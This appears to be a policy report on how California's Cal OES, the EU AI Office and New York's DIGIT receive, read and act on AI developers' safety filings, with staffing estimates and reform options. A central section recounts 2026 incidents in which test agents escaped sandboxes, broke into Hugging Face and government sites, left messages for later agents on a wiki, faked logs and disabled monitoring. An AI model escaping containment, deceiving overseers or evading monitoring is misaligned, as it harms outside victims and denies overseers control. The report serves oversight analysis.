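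Another part of the same law has a broader definition of a critical safety incident for employees who raise concerns. It includes a theft of weights that damages only property, and the model does not have to be a frontier model. But this definition only helps decide which employees have the law's special protection, not what their employers must report. Governor Newsom's November recommendations would expand incident reporting, but for now companies report under the narrower definition.

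SB 53 also partly exempts work for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Cal OES might therefore never learn of a serious failure of a model that a developer was running for the armed forces.

Cal OES could also lose incident reports through its own decision. SB 53 lets it designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, even if that standard did not require reports to California. The federal Super Intelligence Force is already working on a reporting system for developers. If the result is strict enough to qualify, Cal OES should get the federal government's firm promise to share copies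 of the reports before designating it. Cal OES would still receive summaries of internal-use risk, because this option covers only incident reports.

### A duty to read some of the filings

Most of what Cal OES receives will probably be the internal-use summaries, which it has no duty to review. A large developer files one every three months by default, but a year could easily pass without an event that meets the definition above.

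The number of summaries also depends on the companies. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that carries out few assessments has little to summarise. But it cannot stop assessing altogether, because every large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

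These published frameworks are the best tool Cal OES has for reading the summaries, because a reader can compare the two to check whether the company did what it promised. If a framework commits the company to testing each new model's ability to evade monitoring before employees use it widely, and the summary doesn't mention such a test, the reader has reason to ask why. Developers must publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, so a reader can also see when a company weakens a promise it has failed to keep.

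#### The first annual report

The California Assembly Budget Committee treats 1 January 2027 as the deadline for Cal OES's first annual report on incidents. Cal OES must anonymise the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety, national security or a developer's cybersecurity. If Cal OES has reviewed only one or two incidents, almost any detail could identify the company, so the first report may be very short.

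The report does not have to cover the summaries. If Cal OES read all of them and found the same weakness at five companies, it would have no duty to tell the Legislature. SB 53 exempts the summaries from the public-records law, but it doesn't forbid the agency to publish how many it has received, how many its staff have read and how many led to a question to the developer. The portal's public page gives none of these figures.

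Legislators have some reason to want those numbers, because Cal OES has been slow to report problems with another technical project. It planned to finish a new digital 911 system by 2022 at an estimated five-year cost of $132 million. It paused the work in late 2024 after emergency call centres reported lost and misrouted calls. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million, and the completion date had moved to 2030. Staff of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee wrote that Cal OES's earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges".

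The 911 delays don't show that Cal OES will handle AI filings badly, because a telephone network and a confidential inbox are very different projects. The final budget funds an independent technical evaluation, outside oversight and an audit of the 911 project. Its entry for SB 53 includes nothing similar, so the Legislature will depend on Cal OES's own account of how well the reporting system works.

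### What Cal OES can do with a worrying summary

Suppose a developer writes in a summary that it found no sign that its model could evade the developer's monitoring. A reader at Cal OES notices that the summary leaves out a test the developer promised in its framework. The reader could ask the developer about the test, but SB 53 does not require it to answer. Cal OES also cannot demand the test results, examine the model or order the developer to run the test.

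Only the Attorney General can take the company to court. A large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to file a document or report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company that lies about such risk in its summaries is therefore breaking the law. However, a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that hardly looked for a risk could also truthfully say it found no sign of one.

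The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is about 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's ceiling is 3%. The industry groups told the Legislature that $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error, but a court would presumably set a much smaller penalty for one. The more serious problem is that a company with billions in revenue could treat the maximum as a minor expense. Even if it filed four false summaries in a year, it would owe at most $4 million for them.

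Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for those that don't.

#### Getting a summary to the Attorney General

Having one department read the summaries and another enforce the law creates a practical difficulty. The clause that lets Cal OES share incident reports does not mention the summaries, which only personnel with a specific need to know may see. A lawyer preparing a case about a false summary surely needs to know what was in it, but an official worried about breaking the confidentiality rule might hesitate to send it. A short written agreement between the two departments would settle whether it can be shared before a case comes up.

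Companies send their filings to Cal OES, but employees' reports go elsewhere. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they disclose a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, among others, but its list doesn't include Cal OES. An engineer who knew that her employer's latest summary was misleading would probably go to the Attorney General's staff, who may never have seen the summary. The Attorney General can pass her report to other state agencies, which would let Cal OES compare it with the filing.

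### Protecting the summaries

The confidentiality rules are good but limited. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to protect the summaries from unauthorised access. The Legislature exempted them from public-records requests on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

SB 53 leaves Cal OES to decide whether to assign sensitivity levels, log who opens each document or set a date for deleting old ones. If eight companies filed every quarter, Cal OES would have 160 summaries after five years, many of them describing how a company monitors its models and where that monitoring has failed. When an intruder reached the federal system for chemical plants in 2024, the files at risk went back to 2007. Cal OES would have little use for a summary of a model retired years ago, but a thief could still learn from it how the company's monitoring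 works.

The industry groups warned that without "ironclad safeguards" the summaries could make Californians less safe, and they called the quarterly schedule unnecessary. The safety concern is fair, but the danger is manageable with so few documents, which staff could keep on a computer with no network connection. The objection to the schedule is weaker, because a developer can train a model, have its employees use it and replace it within a few months, so an annual summary might describe models that nobody uses any more. SB 53 also lets a company propose another reasonable schedule.

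Cal OES can send incident reports to federal scientists who test AI models, but it has no clear authority to send them summaries, which it will probably need help with more often. It may be able to share summaries with contractors instead, if it can treat them as its own personnel. The Department of Justice included consultants in its estimate, and the Department of Technology has money for them. The budget entry for Cal OES doesn't mention consultants, although its $618,000 may leave room for a few weeks of a specialist's time.

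### Are two people enough?

SB 53 does not require the state to publish a list of large frontier developers, so any count is partly a guess. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected no more than 15 companies to cross the same computing threshold in 2024, and California's revenue test removes some of those. If eight developers, a reasonable number for illustration, each file every quarter, Cal OES will receive 32 summaries a year. Two people who each work 1,700 hours a year would have about 106 hours for each summary, or about 94 if more time for training and meetings leaves them with 1,500 productive hours each.

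| Large developers | Summaries a year | Hours per summary (1,700 hours per person) | Hours per summary (1,500 hours per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 170 | 150 |
| 8 | 32 | 106 | 94 |
| 15 | 60 | 57 | 50 |

These figures are for two people who only read summaries. They will probably also run the portal, review incident reports and write the annual report. If that takes half their time, they still have about 50 hours for each of the 32 summaries. A careful reader might need 20 hours for a long one, including time to compare it with the company's framework and previous summary. Two people should therefore have enough time in an ordinary year.

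Reports from the public could change that quickly. After a widely publicised AI accident, 1,000 people might use the portal to describe what they think happened. At 15 minutes each, reading their reports would take 250 hours, which is all the time the two employees have in a month. Cal OES does not have to review public reports, so it could put them aside, but it might then miss one from a customer who had seen an incident that the developer had not reported.

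A team of two is also vulnerable to turnover. If one person leaves, the team loses half its capacity and that person's memory of earlier filings. California would then have to find a replacement in a field where companies pay far more than the state does.

#### Whether time, expertise or legal power runs out first

Expertise is a more serious limit than time. Two people cannot know enough about biology, cyberattacks and the behaviour of AI agents to judge every claim a developer might make. But the summaries cover fewer subjects than most AI filings, because they concern what could go wrong inside the company. The most likely questions are whether a model could get around the company's monitoring, and whether it could attack other systems while employees thought it was doing ordinary work. One person who had built or tested monitoring for AI agents could judge much of this and consult a biologist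 when necessary.

The lack of legal power to demand answers is probably the tightest limit of the three. An expert might spend 20 hours on a summary and finish with a list of good questions, but without a right to answers, another 70 hours on the same document would achieve little. Cal OES can fill a gap in its knowledge by hiring carefully or paying a consultant, but only the Legislature can require developers to answer.

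Giving the office the power to demand answers might not require more staff at first. If each of 32 summaries a year took 20 hours to review, and one in five led to a 150-hour follow-up, the workload would be 32 × (20 + 0.2 × 150), or 1,600 hours a year. That is about half of two people's time, which would leave the rest for the portal and incident reports. A serious incident, or a year in which most summaries raised questions, would overwhelm them.

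Some developers would probably answer informal questions even if the law did not require them to. Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the Legislature that the law would formalise practices the company already followed. But a company that has found a problem it does not want to discuss is much less likely to cooperate, and Cal OES could not compel it to answer.

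## What authorities did when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

In 2026 AI agents escaped from developers' test environments and got into systems belonging to other companies and to governments. The incidents tested only two of the four recipients, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the EU AI Office. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had no reporting rule in force. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews services offered to the Chinese public, and the developers known to have lost control of agents were American. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, listed those developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

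### Eight weeks of warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards and put them in an environment that it had tried to seal off from the internet. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, and the other was a more capable research model that the company did not plan to release. The agents reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, might hold the answers to their test, and they broke in to look. In its technical report, OpenAI gives these dates:

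- 26 May: By this date agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed at about the same time.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- 5 July: Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service, and took it offline. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
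- 8 July: Agents reached the internet again by a different route.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 19 July: OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face had found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible but had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face was therefore the source for the first authority known to have heard about the attack.

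OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that agents were using the software service to leave each other messages.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities but did not name them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The European Commission was one of them. Its officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July, so the Commission probably had about a day's notice of OpenAI's incident.

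### The other break-ins

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's news, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so a break-in may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

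Four outside security researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents between 11 May and 2 July. Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the wiki, but declined to say when it arrived. If the report came after the researchers published, the Commission could already have read much of the story online.

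In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It found the interactions through a wider review of its models' activity, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company says it notified the organisations affected.

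The Australian case, which concerned the Medicare portal, also became public in September. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

"Unclear" in the table marks points that public accounts leave open.

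| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who told which authority | Duty to report | What authorities did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July; earlier escapes from 26 May | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI briefed the Commission before 21 July | None in California, according to Cal OES; disputed in the EU | California's Attorney General investigated and sued; the Commission sent questions |
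| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | During a review in July | Anthropic briefed the Commission before 30 July | Disputed in the EU; unclear in California | The Commission sent questions |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 11 May–2 July | Unclear | OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report by 7 September | EU AI Act, if the incident was serious enough | The Commission examined the report |
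| Australian government websites (OpenAI) | June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Australia opened an inquiry; California cited the case in its lawsuit |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | By late September, through a review | OpenAI says it notified those affected; date unclear | No federal duty | California's Attorney General widened his inquiry |

No public account shows an authority first learning of any of these incidents from a mandatory filing, though the Commission may have done so in the German case. In the other cases, authorities learned from the victim, private briefings or company announcements. The companies filed incident reports with the Commission, according to ECO, but the Commission learned of some cases from the press.

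### Did the law require a report on Hugging Face?

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

He was clearly right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. The same condition applies to theft of a model's weights. Nothing public suggests harm close to what the law defines as catastrophic.

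Of the four kinds of reportable incident, only deception of the developer can be reportable when nobody is hurt. Summaries of the law often leave it out. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, listed only the other three, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes reportable incidents as only those involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about.

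Mission Local, citing the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The Next Web reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also found that agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies (*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

SB 53 excludes deception only in a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but that overstates the exclusion. A lawyer could argue that nobody had asked the agents to falsify logs, but OpenAI could reply that an agent told to hack, with its safeguards off, will naturally cover its tracks.

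Even if the exclusion did not apply, the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents taking over part of their developer's network and then entering another company's is at least plausible evidence of such a risk. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the case was closer than he suggests.

He also gave it 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their detailed reports. Cal OES may have had private information, but if it relied on public accounts, it decided before much of the evidence on deception was available. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't answer the question about deception.

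A later OpenAI case fits the definition better. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If these agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. Lawyers could still dispute whether disabling monitoring counts as deception and how much risk it shows. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent Cal OES a report.

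#### What a lower threshold would have changed

Even if SB 53 had covered any escape by an agent, whether or not it injured anyone, developers would still have had 15 days from discovery to report it. The deadline would have depended on which event counted as the discovery.

| What OpenAI staff saw | Date | Report due | Timing against the break-in of 11–13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the internet | 26 May | 10 June | 31 days before it began |
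| Alert about probing of the network | 27 June | 12 July | On its second day |
| Agents in control of an internal service | 5 July | 20 July | A week after it ended |
| The link to Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | Three weeks after it ended |

Only a report on the May escape would have reached the state in time. OpenAI might have argued that it had not discovered an incident in May, because one team had seen something odd but its incident responders had not understood what it meant. Cal OES would also have received the report three weeks before its SB 53 funding began, and it has no power to stop a test.

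California's short incident form would have added almost nothing after OpenAI had published 37 pages on the incident and METR and Redwood had published another 91. A report filed before then could have helped if an official had phoned OpenAI and asked whether the agents could get out again.

Under the EU's code of practice, OpenAI had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal service counted as a serious breach, the report was due on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent it.

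#### The European dispute

The dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models matters here because the research model that carried out most of the break-in was never released, as The Next Web points out. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This theory would cover both models. Hardwareluxx adds that the Act's research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. An agent loose on the internet is in real-world conditions, but a court might decide that an accidental escape does not count as a test.

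The harm also has to be serious enough under the Act. The agents obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. It is doubtful that this amounts to serious harm to property, so the companies may have briefed the Commission without being legally required to.

### Who investigated

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, went furthest. He had opened an investigation by early September, announced a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. SB 53 lets him seek penalties for missed filings, but accounts of the lawsuit describe only two claims, both under more general law. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community.

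According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during his investigation that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. None of the known filings included that number. International Business Times UK cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Bonta's subpoena, a much stronger tool than any Cal OES has, had not produced a full answer after almost seven weeks.

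The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The state's other requests matter more. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

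In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had made a transparent effort to address the problem. The company has published more about its failures than the law required, and part of the case against it draws on what it published. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

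Bonta also had a relationship with OpenAI that did not depend on SB 53. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

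Other American authorities relied on general powers too. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which would mean the disclosure did not prompt it.

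Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, "to little avail," according to Mission Local. IAPS's policy analysis, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, warned that what policymakers learned depended on voluntary disclosure, and listed questions for Congress to ask. One was whether OpenAI had found the breach before or after Hugging Face did. OpenAI later disclosed in its technical report that Hugging Face had found it first. If the company had left that out, Congress would have needed a subpoena to find out.

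The European Commission moved more slowly than Bonta but used its AI law. Virkkunen convened the AI Office's scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents. The same day, dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that she had confirmed for the first time that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received formal requests for information. The Commission sent detailed questions about the incidents on 6 November. By then Bonta had had subpoena power over OpenAI for five weeks, and he sued ten days later.

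### Whose evidence the authorities used

All these authorities relied heavily on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to tell them. No public account describes an official examining the models, rerunning a test or searching a developer's logs.

In November 2025, Bonta's office announced that it would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It is unclear how many it had hired by the time of the lawsuit. The AI Office had technical staff and could call on its panel, but it was still asking the companies how many incidents there had been.

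By November, Michael Chen had moved from the University of Oxford to Cal OES. He co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice. His background could make a real difference in a team of two if his job includes reading the filings.

METR and Redwood supplied the best independent analysis, on terms set by OpenAI. Mission Local reports that they could examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the escape in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An authority can therefore learn a lot from their report about how the agents behaved, but very little about whether the company was careless, which is what a regulator or prosecutor most needs to know.

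The victims had evidence that OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and the researchers in the German case worked from the wiki's record of edits. When an agent leaves the test environment, it creates an independent record on somebody else's computers. Regulators usually have no such record of a private test. If a victim were willing to share its logs, an authority with even one good security engineer could compare them with the developer's account, without needing any power over the developer.

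### Did the channels fail, or did nobody have to use them?

Critics of California's system can say that it missed the first widely known case of AI agents attacking another company on their own, the kind of event it should catch. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Cal OES has not published how many filings it has received, so outsiders can't tell whether she is right to worry.

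However, the evidence from California suggests that the main problem was the law's reporting threshold. If Cal OES interprets the law correctly, OpenAI did not have to report the incident to it, so the incident did not test the portal or its staff. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that the stronger bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI, which opposed that bill, has also called for a wider law.

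A high reporting threshold does not show that the reporting channel works. If all 80 or so losses of control at OpenAI had required reports, handling the reports from that one developer would have taken 4,000 hours, assuming 20 hours to read each report and another 150 hours for each of the one in five that analysts followed up. Two analysts together have about 3,000 hours a year.

California might also have received a warning through the confidential summaries that large developers must send it about risk from internal use of their models. The law requires these summaries even if nobody has been injured, and a large developer on the default schedule would have sent at least one between the May escape and the end of August. If OpenAI had assessed what the escape meant for catastrophic risk, it should have sent Cal OES a summary of that assessment. If it did and nobody read the summary in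 time, the channel failed after all, but the public cannot know whether this happened because the summaries are confidential.

In Europe, the AI Office did receive reports, so the threshold explains less there. The weakness was slow follow-up, since the office did not send its detailed questions about the reports until November.

Some reports may have been missing because the companies had not discovered the incidents. Anthropic, for example, found its three break-ins only when it went back and looked. A reporting duty that begins on discovery has no effect before then, even if the reporting threshold is low and the office receiving the reports is good. It may even reward a company for not looking. SB 53 counters this only indirectly, through the safety frameworks that large developers must follow, and California funds nobody to check whether those developers search their logs.

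## Ways to give a recipient more capacity

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has two positions for its AI work and no right to demand answers, while the EU AI Office has strong powers but too few engineers, so the same remedy would not help both. The table compares five options for designing or improving such an office, using the five questions for checking an agency. The costs are rough estimates.

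| Option | Question it helps with | Cost | Time needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire specialists on special pay | Who reads | About $320,000 per person a year, including computers | Up to two years for a large team | The specialists cannot make a developer send anything |
| Charge developers fees | Who reads, and how the office stores filings | Perhaps $1 million a year per developer for a 15-person office | A new law and a budget cycle | The office depends on a few companies for its income |
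| Use private verifiers | Who reads, and follow-up if the law guarantees access | Perhaps $2 million a year per developer | One to two years | The verifier avoids offending the company |
| Redesign the filings | Whether staff must read, who reads, and what changed | A few months of staff time | Months for a form, a year or more for a new legal definition | Reports arrive faster than staff can read them |
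| Let software read first | Who reads | A few dollars a document, plus checking | Weeks or months | It misses what filers have learned to hide |

None of these gives an office the power to question a developer or order it to change something. Only a legislature can do that.

### Hiring specialists on special terms

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. With better pay and looser nationality rules than the EU AI Office, it had grown to around 250 people by August 2025.

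The Associated Press's figures imply a budget of about $80 million a year, or $320,000 per person, which pays for computers and outside research as well as salaries. At the same rate, a team of six covering biology, cyberattacks and the behaviour of AI agents would cost about $1.9 million a year.

Cal OES's main problem is that it has only two positions. California gives it $309,000 for each, nearly the British figure. That is a reasonable amount, and Cal OES could hire a good engineer with it if state pay rules let enough of the money go to salary.

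The institute has no power to compel filings. Developers let it test their models because they want the results or the goodwill, and they can stop. If a company withheld an embarrassing test result, the institute's staff would be well qualified to interpret it but would have no right to see it. Because the institute relies on developers' cooperation, it also has a reason to soften its public criticism of them.

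This option suits the EU AI Office best because the Office already has the powers the British institute lacks. The Office would need to hire faster and pay better.

### Charging developers for the cost

New York is trying to fund its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) partly by charging the companies it supervises. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for large developers as California. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, these developers must register with DIGIT, file a disclosure statement at least every other year, send a risk assessment every quarter and pay the charges, known as assessments.

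The size of these charges is unclear, but they need not be large. *Coordinated Disclosure* proposed a clearinghouse with 15 staff that would cost about $8 million a year. If eight developers split that equally, each would pay about $1 million a year, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The same eight could cover everything California now gives Cal OES for $77,250 each.

Fees can make an office dependent on the companies it supervises. If the state divides the cost among companies in proportion to their revenue, one very large developer might pay half, and a lawsuit over its bill could leave the office short of money for years. The legislature can reduce this risk by setting the office's budget first and then dividing it among the companies. If a company leaves the state, its competitors' bills rise and the office's budget stays the same. The law should also reserve the money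 for reading and storing filings, because a legislature short of cash will be tempted to spend it elsewhere.

#### New York's office so far

DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so DIGIT can borrow people who already supervise companies. WRFA reported in September 2026 that Marc Gilman, the deputy director responsible for the Act, was DIGIT's first full-time hire. Department staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due in the following weeks and months. The state has not said publicly how many people DIGIT will have.

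The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January. Public accounts don't include the number of companies that have registered. The state can act against companies that don't register, though a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

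New York has also arranged outside help from a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. At the British cost per person, $55 million would pay for about 17 people over ten years. The centre should name its donors, since a donation from a developer would create the same conflict as a fee paid directly to an evaluator. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

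DIGIT must publish an annual report that summarises incident reports, makes observations about the safety of frontier models and recommends changes to the law. This duty is broader than California's and gives DIGIT a reason to read the quarterly assessments too, because its staff will need material for the safety observations.

California might get a far more powerful body with similar funding. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature on budgets, has reviewed a proposed measure that would create an AI commission funded by registration fees and annual assessments. The commission could investigate companies, certify evaluators, issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a system's capabilities. Using any of those powers would take far more staff than reading 32 summaries a year.

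### Using independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a state recognises to check developers' safety claims. California adopted a system for approving these organisations in September 2026 through Senate Bill 813. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill defines one as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise. The auditor can test whether a model complies with state law or meets a more advanced safety standard.

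The agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to use an auditor, as CalMatters noted in September. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, does require independent audits of compliance with safety rules, The Paypers reports.

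Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside monitoring, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to accept it. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, could see logs and unreleased models that no filing would describe. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise or narrow it to exclude an awkward test, and the government learns nothing from an evaluator who reports only to the company.

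If an auditor examined each developer for four dangers a year and spent 1,500 hours on each danger, as in the estimate for the EU AI Office, the audits would cost $1.8 million a year per developer at $300 an hour. The state would still have to read the results. Reading one report a year from each of eight developers, at 40 hours per report, would take 320 hours a year, which even Cal OES could manage.

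#### When the audited company pays

An auditor with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income if it offends one of them. It can keep the client without lying by choosing an easier test, accepting the company's explanation of an odd result, or describing a serious problem in mild words. A state official with little expertise would probably not notice any of this.

Removing the fee helps but does not solve the problem. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous described a "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that they keep working with auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR needs access as much as a commercial auditor needs fees. Saurous's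 statement is evidence that the pressure exists, but it doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding.

A state can protect auditors by assigning them to developers and paying them from a common fund, so that no company can reward or punish its own auditor. It can also give auditors a legal right of access, so that they don't need an invitation. This second protection matters more for a group like METR. Neither protection helps much if only three or four organisations can do the audits, because their staff will still meet the same companies every year and may hope to work for them.

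A government that uses verification organisations also needs someone on staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one. If California hired no engineers and relied entirely on these organisations, it would have to trust the auditor instead of the developer.

### Redesigning the filings

Changing the documents an agency receives is usually the cheapest way to give it more capacity. Cal OES asks for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but SB 53 does not set a format for the summaries of risk from internal use. A useful form might have ten fixed fields, including the number of tests, the attempts allowed in each, whether safeguards were on, who ran the tests, and which tests in its framework the company did not run. A reader could then compare eight companies on one page.

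With 32 summaries a year, a form that cut reading time from 20 hours to 12 per summary would save 256 hours. If the form also covered the obvious questions in advance and cut the share of summaries needing a 150-hour follow-up from one in five to one in ten, it would save another 480. Cal OES could publish a voluntary form within a few months, and it would at least be easy to see which companies didn't use it.

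Fixed fields encourage companies to report only what those fields cover. A developer that found something strange outside the ten fields might leave it out and still submit a complete form. The form should therefore include an open question about anything that surprised staff, and a few fields should change each year.

#### Faster reports and lower thresholds

New York will require critical safety incident reports within 72 hours. A report for Governor Gavin Newsom in November recommended 48 hours for California in place of 15 days, along with a wider definition that covers loss of control. The OpenAI case gives a rough test of that combination. If each warning sign had counted as a discovery, the reports would have been due on these dates:

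| What OpenAI staff saw | Report due after 48 hours | Time before the break-in of 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the internet, 26 May | 28 May | 44 days |
| Alert about probing of the network, 27 June | 29 June | 12 days |
| Agents in control of an internal service, 5 July | 7 July | 4 days |

With a 48-hour deadline, all three reports would have reached the state before the attack, whereas a 15-day deadline would have brought in only the first. Three reports from the same company in six weeks would also have been hard to dismiss as a single odd event. The reports would have been short because OpenAI did not yet understand what its agents were doing, so a law with this deadline should require a brief notice first and a fuller account later.

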